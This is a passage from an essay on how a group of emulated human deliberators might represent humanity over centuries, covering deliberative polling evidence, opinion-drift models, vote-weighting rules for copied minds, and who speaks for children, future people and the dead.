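A third design has two chambers, one chosen by lottery and one for competence, which must both agree before any irreversible step. Brennan has suggested something similar for ordinary politics. The Cato Institute's review of his book describes a council of the knowledgeable that could veto democratic decisions. Suppose each chamber wrongly approves one harmful proposal in ten, and their errors are independent. Only one harmful proposal in 100 would get through both. If each chamber also approves nine good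 proposals in ten, 81 good proposals in 100 would pass and the rest would be delayed. A second chamber would help less if both made the same mistakes, which is likely if their members came from the same few countries.

Two chambers would suit decisions that can wait. A veto protects the status quo, so it would do harm if waiting were dangerous, as Wyeth thinks it is while uncontrolled AI remains a threat. The lottery chamber could still reject the philosophers' conclusions, so believers would have less reason to fear being ruled by atheists. Members of the competent chamber would still need to convince somebody that they belonged there. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already puts more knowledgeable people in charge and avoids both of Estlund's objections. The organisers could follow that model by letting the public elect the competent chamber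 from a list of qualified volunteers. A devout voter might then choose a theologian, whom a panel of philosophers would probably have passed over.

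## Whether a sample stays representative after centuries of discussion

However the organisers choose the deliberators, the group will match humanity's views only for as long as its members keep their own. If a century of discussion changes nearly every member's mind, the group will end up with views that most of the people it represents don't share. But the discussion has to change some minds to be more useful than a cheaper opinion poll.

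The political scientist James Fishkin offers an answer to this dilemma through his deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring the same people together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, say the aim is to learn what the public would "really think" if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly and people to discuss it with. On this view, the group represents the opinions the public would have under good conditions, even if those are far from the opinions it has now.

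The whole public never deliberates under those conditions, so nobody can check the claim directly. It depends on the assumption that a second random sample, treated the same way, would reach a similar result. If one sample ended up 80% in favour of a proposal and another 80% against, they couldn't both show what the public would think, and nobody could tell which was right. Even before anyone had spoken, luck in the draw would typically make two random groups of 100 differ by about 7 percentage points on an evenly divided question. A much larger gap at the end would mean the result depended on who happened to be in the room, or on who spoke first.

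### What a long weekend of discussion does

In September 2019, 526 American voters gathered at a hotel in Dallas for a deliberative poll called "America in One Room". From Thursday to Sunday they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator. They also gave participants briefing papers with arguments on both sides and let them question experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the event, participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people filled in the same questionnaires at home.

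The control group's views barely changed, but some of the participants' views changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Support for letting people stay who had come to America illegally as children rose from 36% to 61% among Republicans and from 89% to 95% among Democrats. But the parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, though chance could explain so small a change.

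In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) count 26 proposals on which the parties began at opposite extremes, and report that they moved significantly closer on 20 of them. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay in Persuasion by a member of the polling team, gives the number as 26, not 20. On average, participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four topics, so discussion didn't push everyone in one political direction.

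According to the essay, later weekends on climate change and democratic reform also brought the parties closer together. This is mildly encouraging for Fishkin's assumption, but a real test would give two samples the same question. The Dallas weekend allowed a rough version of that test, since researchers could compare its 40 or so small groups. But even if all the groups moved alike, the cause could have been a slant in the papers they all read or the experts they all heard.

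Most of the changes didn't last. Ten months later, the participants' views had moved a long way back towards where they started, and any lasting effect seems to vanish when they are compared with the control group. But in October 2020, a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by only 4 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a civic awakening, because participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. That may be right, but if their policy views had mostly gone back, it is hard to say that their votes expressed what they concluded in Dallas.

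The researchers don't think the reversal undermines the poll, because it is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, participants go home to their usual friends and news. If going home is what changed their opinions back, the worry is that emulated deliberators, who never go home, might keep changing theirs.

### When people start out agreeing

Discussion can also drive people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

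*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that views became more extreme and more uniform even when people stated them anonymously, which suggests that people weren't just saying what their companions wanted to hear. Sunstein's explanation is that like-minded people hear mostly arguments for their own side, and that they compare their views with those of the people around them and adjust. Fishkin tries to prevent the first with balanced materials and mixed groups, and the second with confidential questionnaires and no show of hands. The Dallas and Colorado results are therefore compatible, though the two events differed in so many ways that we can't tell which part of the design mattered most.

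A worldwide group of emulations would be as mixed as the Dallas groups on most questions, but not on questions about emulation, because every member would have agreed to a scan. Discussion might make them more certain of a view most of them already held about what society owes to emulations. A moderator can keep 13 people in one conversation for a weekend, but over centuries 100 people will choose their own friends, and a mixed group could split into like-minded ones.

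The group would also be cut off from everyone else. Sunstein (2009) argues that once a group separates itself, its members can dismiss what outsiders think and keep polarising uninterrupted as they talk. His main example is terrorist networks, which recruit for extreme views, so his argument may not apply to a carefully chosen panel. But the panel would be more isolated than any terrorist cell has been, because its members would have to wait six weeks for outsiders to answer a question.

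Even if two samples agreed, they might not have found the better argument. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) describes a study of more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people. The juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured before the discussion. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that the case for a higher award has an advantage in argument. Another jury would probably have shifted the same way, but that wouldn't show that the higher awards were fairer. Moral arguments could have similar asymmetries. For instance, it may be easier to argue for preventing one more death than for accepting a small risk of it.

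### How chance could erase disagreement

No group has ever deliberated for a century, so researchers have to explore the long run with models. The simplest one comes from population genetics, where biologists use it to study how a gene can spread or disappear by chance. When applied to deliberation, the model assumes that once a year each deliberator picks a member of the group at random (possibly herself) and adopts that person's view. No view is more attractive than any other. This process, called neutral drift, slowly removes variety even though nobody is trying to persuade anybody.

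Take variety to be the chance that two different members disagree. After a round of copying, two members can disagree only if they copied different people. In a group of N, they copy the same person with probability 1/N, so on average

variety after t rounds = starting variety × (1 − 1/N)^t

With 100 deliberators, variety falls by 1% a year and half of it is gone in 69 years. At 1,000 times human speed, that takes about 25 calendar days.

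| Deliberators | Subjective years to lose half the variety | Calendar days | Variety left after 100 subjective years | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.003% | practically none |
| 100 | 69 | 25 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 253 | 90% | 61% |

If deliberators copy one another's views at random, one view eventually takes over completely. Copying is as likely to raise a view's share as to lower it by the same amount, so a view that starts with share p keeps an average share of p over many runs. Since every run ends with the view held by everyone or by nobody, it must take over in a fraction p of the runs.

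Suppose 60% of the deliberators start out thinking that humanity should settle other planets, and 40% think it shouldn't. In six runs out of ten the group ends up unanimously in favour, and in the other four unanimously against. The process is fair on average, but every single run gives a badly unrepresentative result, and humanity might get only one run. Averaging a thousand runs wouldn't help much, because it would give the 60% that the organisers already knew from the survey on the first day.

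Both a group that had drifted for 500 years and a group that had found a decisive argument would vote almost unanimously, so the vote wouldn't show which had happened.

Drift depends on how often people copy one another, and the assumption that each member does so once a year on every question is arbitrary. If only a fraction m of the members copy somebody in a given year, the variety of views is multiplied by about 1 − 2m/N each year when m is small. With 100 deliberators and m at 0.5%, half of the variety would remain after about 6,900 years. A century of drift could therefore be serious or negligible, depending on how readily adults change their minds for good.

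### Whether people keep their first views

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey data from Americans who answered the same questions three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of how people answer. In one, people actively update their views, so each answer starts from the last one and changes tend to last. In the other, people have settled dispositions, and a different answer is only a temporary departure from them.

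The third interview can separate these accounts. If people update, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If those changes were only temporary or mistaken, we would expect about half of these people, 129, to give the new answer again, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

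Of the 183 items examined, 75 showed no sign of updating. On most items, fewer than 1% of people changed lastingly, and the share was never above 5%. A lasting change by 1% of people every two years is 0.5% a year. At that rate, a group of 100 would keep half its variety for 6,900 years.

Their method can understate change. Careless or mistaken answers make people look more settled than they are. The model also doesn't count it as updating when everyone shifts in the same direction by the same amount, even though a shared shift would carry a group away from the public. But other researchers mostly agree about the basic pattern. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a preprint, says studies have converged on low rates of lasting change in adulthood.

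If people are attached to their first views, a model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen suits them better than neutral drift does. In its simplest version, each person's view in the next round is

a × the group's average view + (1 − a) × the person's own starting view

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how open people are to influence. Suppose a is 0.8 and the average view on whether goodness requires faith is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Sri starts at 8, and her Czech friend starts at 2. Sri moves to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8, which is 5.6, and the Czech moves to 4.4. They then stay 1.2 points apart for ever. They have influenced each other a great deal, but their disagreement survives.

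A group may stop resembling the public even if its members still disagree, because less open members pull the average towards their own views. If half of the group starts at 2 with an openness of 0.5, and the other half starts at 8 with an openness of 0.9, the average moves from 5 to 3. If people who are sure that God has revealed the truth are also harder to move, the group could drift towards their view without hearing any new argument for it. The same would happen with committed atheists if they were harder to move.

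For ordinary adults over a few years, the Friedkin–Johnsen model clearly fits better. It allows for lasting disagreement, and its assumption that people stay attached to their starting views would help explain why the Dallas participants moved back. But Fishkin's team blamed the participants' old surroundings, which emulated deliberators would have left behind. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in churchgoing, socialising in bars and party membership lasted better than changes in private attitudes, and suggest that social ties and institutions hold those changes in place. Sri's mosque and neighbours supported her old beliefs in the same way. After sixty years without them, her attachment to her starting view may have weakened.

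If the weight on people's starting views fell by 2% a year, only 13% of it would remain after a century, and Sri and the Czech would be less than 0.2 points apart. The survey evidence covers four years at a time, so it can't rule out a decline this slow.

Longer studies find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that people can still change lastingly after major life events, although such change is small compared with the differences between people. The longest human records cover personality rather than opinions. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed people for 50 years and found that, after correcting for measurement error, their rank on a trait at the start had an average correlation of only 0.31 with their rank at the end. People scanned at 50 would presumably change less than teenagers do, but they might deliberate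 for another 500 years.

It is also unclear whether the emulations' views would ever become stable. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes the theory that people pass through "sensitive windows" early in life and then become much harder to change. If the windows close because the brain ages, the operators might keep an emulation at age 20 for centuries, and it might stay impressionable the whole time. If they close because people settle into jobs and marriages, the outcome would depend on how the deliberators lived. Either way, the operators would be choosing how easily the deliberators could change their minds.

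### What a closed group would miss

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few supported one that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think most cultural change of this kind happens because younger people with different views replace older people who die, and only a little happens because adults persuade one another.

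This is a serious problem for the long reflection, because a group with no births would lack the process that seems to have corrected many moral mistakes in the past. Suppose engineers had scanned a representative group of 100 Americans in 1972 and let the emulations deliberate for thirty years. About 40 would have favoured the law at the start, and if adults rarely change such views, many of them might still have favoured it at the end.

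Attitudes toward gay rights are the best evidence on the other side. Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change among adults on all six gay rights questions they examined. They point out that the issue was unusually prominent during the years they studied. Every question a deliberator worked on would be prominent to her, so deliberators might update more as Americans did on gay marriage than as they do on survey questions they have hardly considered. Even on gay rights, though, only a small share of people changed their views.

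The operators could add newly scanned young adults from time to time, but this wouldn't add a new generation. Someone who turns 18 during the five weeks in which the group experiences a century grew up in the same world as its youngest founders. If humanity took an ordinary century to reflect, nearly everyone alive at the start would be dead by the end, and people who grew up amid the argument would have replaced them. A closed group can't show what those people would have thought.

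A closed group also has little contact with changing conditions. Confidence in the leaders of the federal government showed more updating than any other item in the survey, and nearly all of it came from the panel during which a new president took office. People changed their answers because something in the world had changed. Nothing comparable would happen to the deliberators unless the operators arranged it. Sri, for example, hasn't lost a harvest in sixty years. If the group recommended that nobody should own land, its members could not watch a village try it and fail, because the year the village needed would last a thousand years for them.

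Replacing members who withdraw could bring back some of the lost variety. In the drift model with 100 deliberators who each copy another member's view once a year, replacing one member a year with a random newcomer would indefinitely keep variety at about two-thirds of humanity's. Replacing one member a decade would keep only about 17%. Yearly replacement would need 100 extra scans per subjective century, and the newcomers would come from the same minority of people who accept a scan.

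Real newcomers would also face colleagues who already had answers to everything they said. A young woman from Lagos who joins in the group's third century may give way to the long-standing members within a year, whether or not those members are right. It might be better to let newcomers deliberate among themselves first, and then compare their conclusions with the group's.

### Telling reasons from imitation

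Fishkin's answer to the dilemma works only if people change their minds because of reasons. If Sri gives up a belief because she heard a good argument, her neighbours might have given it up too. But if she gives it up because her friends had, because she admires one of them, or because she is tired of defending it, her new view is little evidence of what anyone else would think on reflection.

The deliberative polls can't fully separate these causes. Fishkin and colleagues report that information on its own changed few or no opinions in earlier polls that tested it. So discussion seems essential, but it exposes participants to both arguments and other people.

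Emulation would allow better experiments, because the operators could restart Sri from her template and change one thing at a time. If her Czech friend's kindness changed her mind about faith and goodness, she should reach the same conclusion after getting to know another atheist who was kind, and return to her old belief if she learned that her friend's kindness was an act. If she was imitating the people around her, her views should depend on how many of them disagreed with her, even when they gave no arguments. The operators could test this by placing her in one group where most members think goodness requires faith and in another where most don't, with the same arguments available in both.

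The operators could test whether status is changing members' minds by having several of them present the same argument and seeing whether it succeeds only when the most admired one makes it. Someone who follows an admired friend is also likely to copy that friend on unrelated matters. If Sri adopted the Czech's opinions about taxes and music at around the same time, the group should give less weight to her change of mind about God.

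Tired people may stop objecting without being convinced, so the first sign of fatigue would be a gap between what members say aloud and how they vote in secret. But after a few decades, people might come to believe what they had stopped disputing. The operators could then give members a long rest from the subject and see whether the disagreement returns. Secret ballots alone may not be enough, because the Colorado results showed that people's anonymous opinions had shifted too.

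Comparing many groups that start from the same scans would also help. If the groups drift, they should end in different places, roughly in proportion to the views they started with. Groups that follow good reasons should end in the same place more often than their starting views predict, but so should groups subject to a rhetorical asymmetry, like the mock juries. To check for such an asymmetry, the operators could give the losing side better advocates and more time, and see whether the groups still move the same way.

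None of these tests would fully separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it, because people often listen to a good argument only because they like the speaker. The tests would also raise a serious ethical problem, since each restarted Sri would be a person who might live for decades as part of an experiment. The operators could also run fifty groups and publish only the one whose verdict they liked, so they would have to announce the number of runs in advance and report every result.

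## Copies, vote weights and the dominance of a few originals

Each time the operators restarted an emulated deliberator to test one of her conclusions, they would create another person with her memories and opinions. If these copies could vote, the tests might change the result. Suppose a group of 100 splits 60 to 40 against settling other planets, and one of the 40 gets enough hardware to run 30 copies of herself. The next vote goes 70 to 60 in favour of settlement, although nobody has changed their mind.

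### How copying breaks one person, one vote

Equal votes work partly because new voters are hard to make. A child takes about 18 years to reach voting age and may then disagree with her parents. But an emulation needs only spare hardware to copy herself, and at first the copy agrees with her about everything.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that copying digital minds could produce centuries' worth of population growth within a fraction of a human lifetime. Digital minds would then be an enormous supermajority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control the government, including welfare payments and property law.

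Refusing to count copies would be hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom favour the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist, so a copy of Sri would matter as much as Sri does. To justify limits on copying and on copies' votes, they ask what people would do if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many babies people made. If anyone could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, a person might have to share her one vote with her copies. Shulman and Bostrom think that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, they may be acceptable for digital minds too.

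Their argument is stronger for deliberators than for ordinary citizens. A citizen uses her vote partly to protect herself, so a copy with less than a full vote has less protection. A deliberator votes on behalf of billions of people who were never scanned, and running a second Sri doesn't add anyone to the people she speaks for. The second Sri should still be treated decently, but that doesn't entitle her to a seat of her own.

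### Whose copies they would be

If nobody regulated copying, most emulations might come from very few people. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy run by emulations, which he calls ems. The *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex illustrates his reasoning with a company that needs a thousand programmers. The company can find one very clever, hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times.

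The second-best programmer then has little to offer, because another copy of the best one costs no more to run. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 people have been scanned and compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within roughly four times the cost of the hardware. Companies that run less productive ems would lose money. So even with ten billion people to scan, he told The Jim Rutt Show, most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive. In the book, he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks up to a thousand originals would supply all the variety of values the economy needs, but an economy may need much less variety than a group that speaks for humanity.

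Hanson expects successful ems to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and devoted to work. He also expects them to be religious and married more often than people today, because he thinks such people are more productive. The labour market might therefore correct two biases among cryonics customers, who are mostly unmarried and often atheists. It would still leave out nearly everyone who isn't an exceptional worker, along with their views about how much of life should be spent working.

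Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, reviewed the book for Econlib and drew a different conclusion from the same premise. He asked why employers who can copy anyone they like wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test* he explains that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. This argument assumes that ems would be slaves. Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* reports that Caplan expects this because most people wouldn't see ems as human, and because humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up.

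In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that ems might be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but finds extreme submission implausible. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in America, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He also argues that threats only seem to help with routine physical labour. Caplan replied in a second piece for Econlib (2016) that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't, built a bomb quickly. Hanson later read about the economics of slavery and still saw no reason to expect all ems to be slaves.

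The Soviet bomb is only one case, and nobody has data on emulated workers, so the question remains open. On either forecast, very few of the voters would be copies of Javanese rice farmers, but the forecasts differ on who would set humanity's values. If Hanson is right and every copy votes, a few hundred high achievers will set those values. If Caplan is right, the copies will tend to vote as their owners wish, so the owners will set them.

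A group set up to deliberate doesn't have to follow the labour market, because it sells nothing and has no competitors to undercut it. An employer who can copy the best programmer gains little from hiring the second-best, but a deliberating group gains a lot from a second point of view and hardly anything from another copy of the first. Its operators might still run more copies of docile deliberators, who would be easier to manage. They could guard against this by publishing a limit on copies per template before anyone knew what each deliberator would say.

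### How many people a crowd of copies is worth

A simple measure shows how far a few originals dominate. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the vote held by the copies of each template, then

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The effective number of templates is the number of equal templates whose votes would be as concentrated as those of the real, unequal ones. With 100 equal templates, each has a 0.01 share of the votes, the squares of the shares add up to 0.01, and the effective number is 1/0.01, or 100. If one template has half the votes and the other 99 divide the rest equally, the squares add up to about 0.2525 and the effective number is about 4.

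Hanson's 1,000 clans would have an effective number of 1,000 only if they were all the same size. Suppose instead that the second-largest clan was half the size of the largest, the third-largest was a third the size of the largest, and so on, as is roughly true of cities in many countries. The largest clan would then have 13% of the votes, and the effective number would be about 34.

The measure understates the power of copies that vote together. A template with 51% of the votes decides everything, even though the effective number is still 3.8. Smaller blocs are powerful too. Suppose that ten of 100 seats belong to copies who always agree, and that the other 90 members each vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. The ten copies will be on the winning side about 85% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), compared with 54% for one member of a group without a bloc,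 even though the effective number is about 53. Copies might well form such blocs, since Hanson expects clans to avoid internal arguments and to act as political units.

A second measure concerns what copies add to the quality of a group's judgement. Suppose that the judgements of m copies vary equally and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m times the variance of a single judgement. For k independent judges it would be 1 ÷ k times. Setting the two equal shows that the copies are worth

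m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.9, a thousand copies are worth 1.1 judges, so the jury theorem's promise that large groups find the right answer does almost nothing for them. A million copies would be no better, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

Copies should become less alike as they live separate lives. A thousand copies are worth about two independent judges if the correlation between copies is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Nobody knows how fast the correlation would fall. The study that followed people from age 16 to 66 found an average correlation of 0.31 between their personality trait scores at the two ages. If two copies each moved that far from their template independently, the correlation between them would be about 0.31 × 0.31, or 0.1. But moral judgement may change at a different rate from personality, and copies living in the same group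 would influence one another and so stay more alike.

### Four ways to count the votes

Suppose the operators run two Sris from the same template for 300 subjective years. One is still devout and the other has become an atheist. Their votes would depend on the rule:

| Rule | What Sri gains by adding a copy | How the two Sris vote after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | A whole extra vote | One vote each |
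| One vote per original | Nothing | Half a vote each |
| Votes by computing time | Votes in proportion to the extra hardware | Equal votes if they run at the same speed |
| Votes by number of people represented | Nothing | They divide their neighbours' votes between them |

One vote per copy treats the two Sris as the separate people they have become. They share fifty years of memories but have since lived six times as long apart, so they may have less in common than most sisters. The rule still rewards copying. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among ems, one commenter suggested making copies wait to vote until they had diverged, much as children wait until they grow up. Others replied that people would design copies that never diverged, and that any required divergence would be easy to fake. For example, a copy could change her taste in music but keep her politics.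 For copies running at 1,000 times human speed, an 18-year wait would take less than a week of calendar time.

Roger Dearnaley proposes one vote per original in *3. Uploading*. He argues that we judge fairness by counting individuals, and that since every upload was once a single biological individual, we should count that person. An upload inherits the original's vote. If the upload makes copies, or if the original survives the scan, they all share that one vote and need a rule for dividing it.

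Suppose Sri has been copied until there are a thousand of her, and 600 become atheists while 400 stay devout. If they have to cast a single joint vote, it goes to the atheists and the devout view isn't counted. If each Sri casts a thousandth of a vote, both views count, but the atheists could then enlarge their share of Sri's vote by making more copies of themselves. *Ideas wanted* proposes halving a person's voting power each time she makes a copy and giving the other half to the copy. Nobody gains by copying under this rule, but each Sri's share depends on who copied whom. If Sri makes a copy and the copy makes another, Sri keeps half a vote and the other two get a quarter each, although all three may have an equal claim to be her.

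Giving each Sri half a vote because they were once the same person seems harsh after 300 years apart. The rule is easier to defend if the votes belong to the people the Sris represent, but it is hard to defend when the group is deciding something about the deliberators, such as whether operators may switch off surplus copies. For those decisions, each copy needs protections that don't depend on how many votes she has.

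Weighting votes by computing time would give faster emulations (ems) more say. Hanson thinks that one vote per em works badly and that weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to her speed, so a thousand copies at human speed cost about as much as one copy at a thousand times human speed, and would get the same number of votes. An em therefore gains no votes by splitting into copies unless the copies use more hardware. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* justifies the rule by noting that an em running at ten times human speed experiences a four-year government as forty years. Another objects that ems who can turn money into speed can turn it into votes. The rule would also greatly dilute the votes of biological people. If they counted at normal speed, 8.2 million ems running 1,000 times faster would have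 as many votes as all of humanity.

Under the fourth rule, a deliberator's votes depend on how many people she stands for. Plurality, a book on technology and democracy, notes that weighted votes are already common, with companies counting shares and federal bodies such as the European Union taking population into account. If Sri represents 80 million people, her two copies represent the same 80 million between them. The organisers could divide the votes equally, or give more to the devout Sri because more of her neighbours still agree with her. But a Javanese woman who grows rice could count as Indonesian, Muslim and a farmer, so somebody would have to decide which members of these groups she stands for, without counting anyone twice.

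Some commenters in *Ideas wanted* looked for ways to avoid counting votes. One imagined a single representative built from everybody's contributed memories, with duplicates merged, so that a million copies of Sri would add no more than one copy would. Nobody knows how to merge memories this way, and Hanson assumes that ems will be too poorly understood for much reorganising. Even if engineers could do it, they would still have to decide which memories were duplicates.

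Which of the four rules is best depends on the purpose. One vote per original is the safest for a verdict on behalf of humanity, because copying a deliberator adds no votes and the rule needs only a record of who was scanned. But if a village and a group of a billion people have one deliberator each, they get equal weight. Weighting votes by the number of people represented would correct that.

### Voting rules that ignore copies

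Instead of keeping records, the organisers might look for a voting rule that copies cannot exploit. In the 1980s the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test called independence of clones, but it deals with copied options rather than copied voters. Suppose 60% of a group want to settle other planets and 40% don't, and each person votes for one plan. If there are two nearly identical settlement plans, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the plan to stay at home wins by 40 to 30 to 30. A rule passes Tideman's test if adding near-duplicates of an option doesn't help or hurt that kind of option.

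This would protect the group from someone who flooded the agenda with variations on a plan. It would also help if several copies of Sri stood for election as chair, because the copies would then be the options being voted on. But it would not reduce the combined voting power of a thousand copies of Sri.

Computer scientists have studied a closer problem, in which one person votes under several names. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer calls a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes. He also requires that no voter ever benefits from abstaining, and looks for rules that meet both conditions while treating all the options alike. These rules may choose the winner partly by chance.

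He proves that all such rules have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, but if even one voter disagrees, a coin flip decides between the two options.

Suppose 99 of 100 deliberators rank settling the planets now first, waiting a thousand years second, and never going last. The other deliberator ranks waiting first, going now second, and never going last. Even if the rule never ignores the votes, going now and waiting each win half the time. The group can rule out never going, which everyone ranks last, but the 99-to-1 majority has no effect on the choice between the other two. If extra supporters could change the outcome of a disputed choice, a voter could add them by voting again under false names.

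Voting rules that don't use chance are even more limited. According to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025), if people can hold any preferences, such a rule can ensure that nobody gains by submitting several votes, possibly different ones, only if it always gives the same result. The paper also describes a more useful result by Fioravanti and Massó for a restricted setting where voters choose which items on a list to accept. There, the only rules that prevent such gains pass each item either if at least one person votes for it or only if everyone does.

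The second kind of threshold might suit irreversible steps. If every deliberator has to approve a step, copying Sri gives her no extra power to block it, because she can already do so alone. The drawback is that any other deliberator can block it too.

These theorems treat extra votes as serving one voter's wishes. That fits copies on their first day but not copies who have lived apart for 300 years. Under a unanimity rule, each of a thousand diverged Sris could object separately. The theorems also assume that nobody can tell who is behind a vote. But the operators of a small group could keep a register of every scan and copy, and weight the votes accordingly. Outsiders would need some way to inspect the register, because the operators are best placed to run copies in secret.

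### When one person carries a continent

The organisers could also use unequal votes to correct an unrepresentative group. In the earlier example, believers were half of humanity but only a sixth of the people who accepted a scan. A group of 60 drawn from the acceptors would have about ten believers. If each believer had 3 votes and everyone else had 0.6, each side would have 30 votes.

Leslie Kish, a statistician who worked on surveys, gave a formula for what such weights cost. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the weighted group is about as precise as an unweighted one with

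(w₁ + w₂ + …)² ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + …)

members. This is the effective number again, with each person's share of the total weight as s. The 60 deliberators have a total weight of 60, and their squared weights add up to 108, so they are worth about 33. The organisers would have paid for 60 scans and got the precision of 33. Like quotas, the weights also can't change which believers accepted, so tripling their votes would triple whatever makes them unlike the believers who refused.

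The effective number of a group falls steeply when one member has to represent a very large population. Africa has about 19% of the world's people. Suppose a group of 100 included only one African, perhaps a software engineer from Nairobi. He would need 19% of the votes to represent the continent in proportion to its population, and the group's effective number would fall from 100 to 23. If the other 99 voted independently and were each equally likely to vote either way, he would be on the winning side about 99% of the time. Most of the 1.5 billion people he represented wouldn't be Kenyan and would never have written software, yet a single conversation late in the deliberation could change all the votes cast for them by changing his mind.

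Survey researchers often cap their weights to avoid this. If the engineer's weight were capped at five times the average, the effective number would recover to about 86, but Africa would have only 5% of the votes.

It could help a little to run 19 copies of one engineer with one vote each, instead of giving him 19 votes. A conversation that changed one copy's mind would then move only one vote, and the effects of chance events in the copies' lives would partly cancel out. The copies would still share his schooling, his family and everything else that made him unlike other Africans. If their judgements settled at a correlation of 0.5, the 19 copies would be equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, so running 18 more copies of the engineer would add about as much as scanning one unrelated African.

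## Speaking for children, future people and the dead

If Africans thought an engineer from Nairobi represented them badly, they could at least say so. Babies, the dead and people not yet born can't, and no lottery could pick them as deliberators. Yet the deliberators' verdict would shape the whole lives of children and future people, and it might undo what many of the dead worked for.

### How many people are missing

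About 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 18, according to *How many children under 5 worldwide* (2024), which uses United Nations estimates. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 2024* (2024) gives 2.3 billion and projects about the same number in the 2050s. The first figure leaves roughly 5.75 billion adults.

The dead far outnumber the living. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, so about 109 billion have died. The bureau's demographers assumed a population and a birth rate for each period since 190,000 BCE, because more than 99% of human history left no demographic data. They think their estimate may be too low, and Scientific American's article of the same title suggests it is far too low.

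PRB projects about 3.8 billion births between 2022 and 2050, which implies about 138 million a year by the 2040s. At that rate, 138 billion people would be born in the next 1,000 years and 138 trillion in the next million years, which is roughly how long a typical mammal species survives. The total could be far lower if humanity dies out sooner, or far higher if it settles other planets.

| How far ahead we count | Future people | Today's adults as a share of living and future people | Share if the dead count too |
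|---|---|---|---|
| To 2050 | 3.8 billion | 48% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 138 billion | 4% | 2% |
| 1 million years | 138 trillion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

If the organisers divided 100 seats by headcount and looked 1,000 years ahead, future people would get 54 seats, the dead 43, living adults 2 and children 1. If they looked a million years ahead, future people would get nearly all the seats. The division would depend on a guess about how long humanity will survive. It would also depend on the verdict, because a faction could claim more seats for future people by planning to create more of them.

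Headcounts also leave out what each person has at stake. A bad decision could fill a future child's life with pain, but it can't cause pain to someone who has already died. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth averaged only about ten years for most of history, so a large share of the dead were small children who never had views about the long-term future. To weigh people by their stakes, the organisers would need answers to some of the questions they want the deliberators to settle, including whether the dead have any stakes and whether being created benefits someone.

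### Who could speak for children

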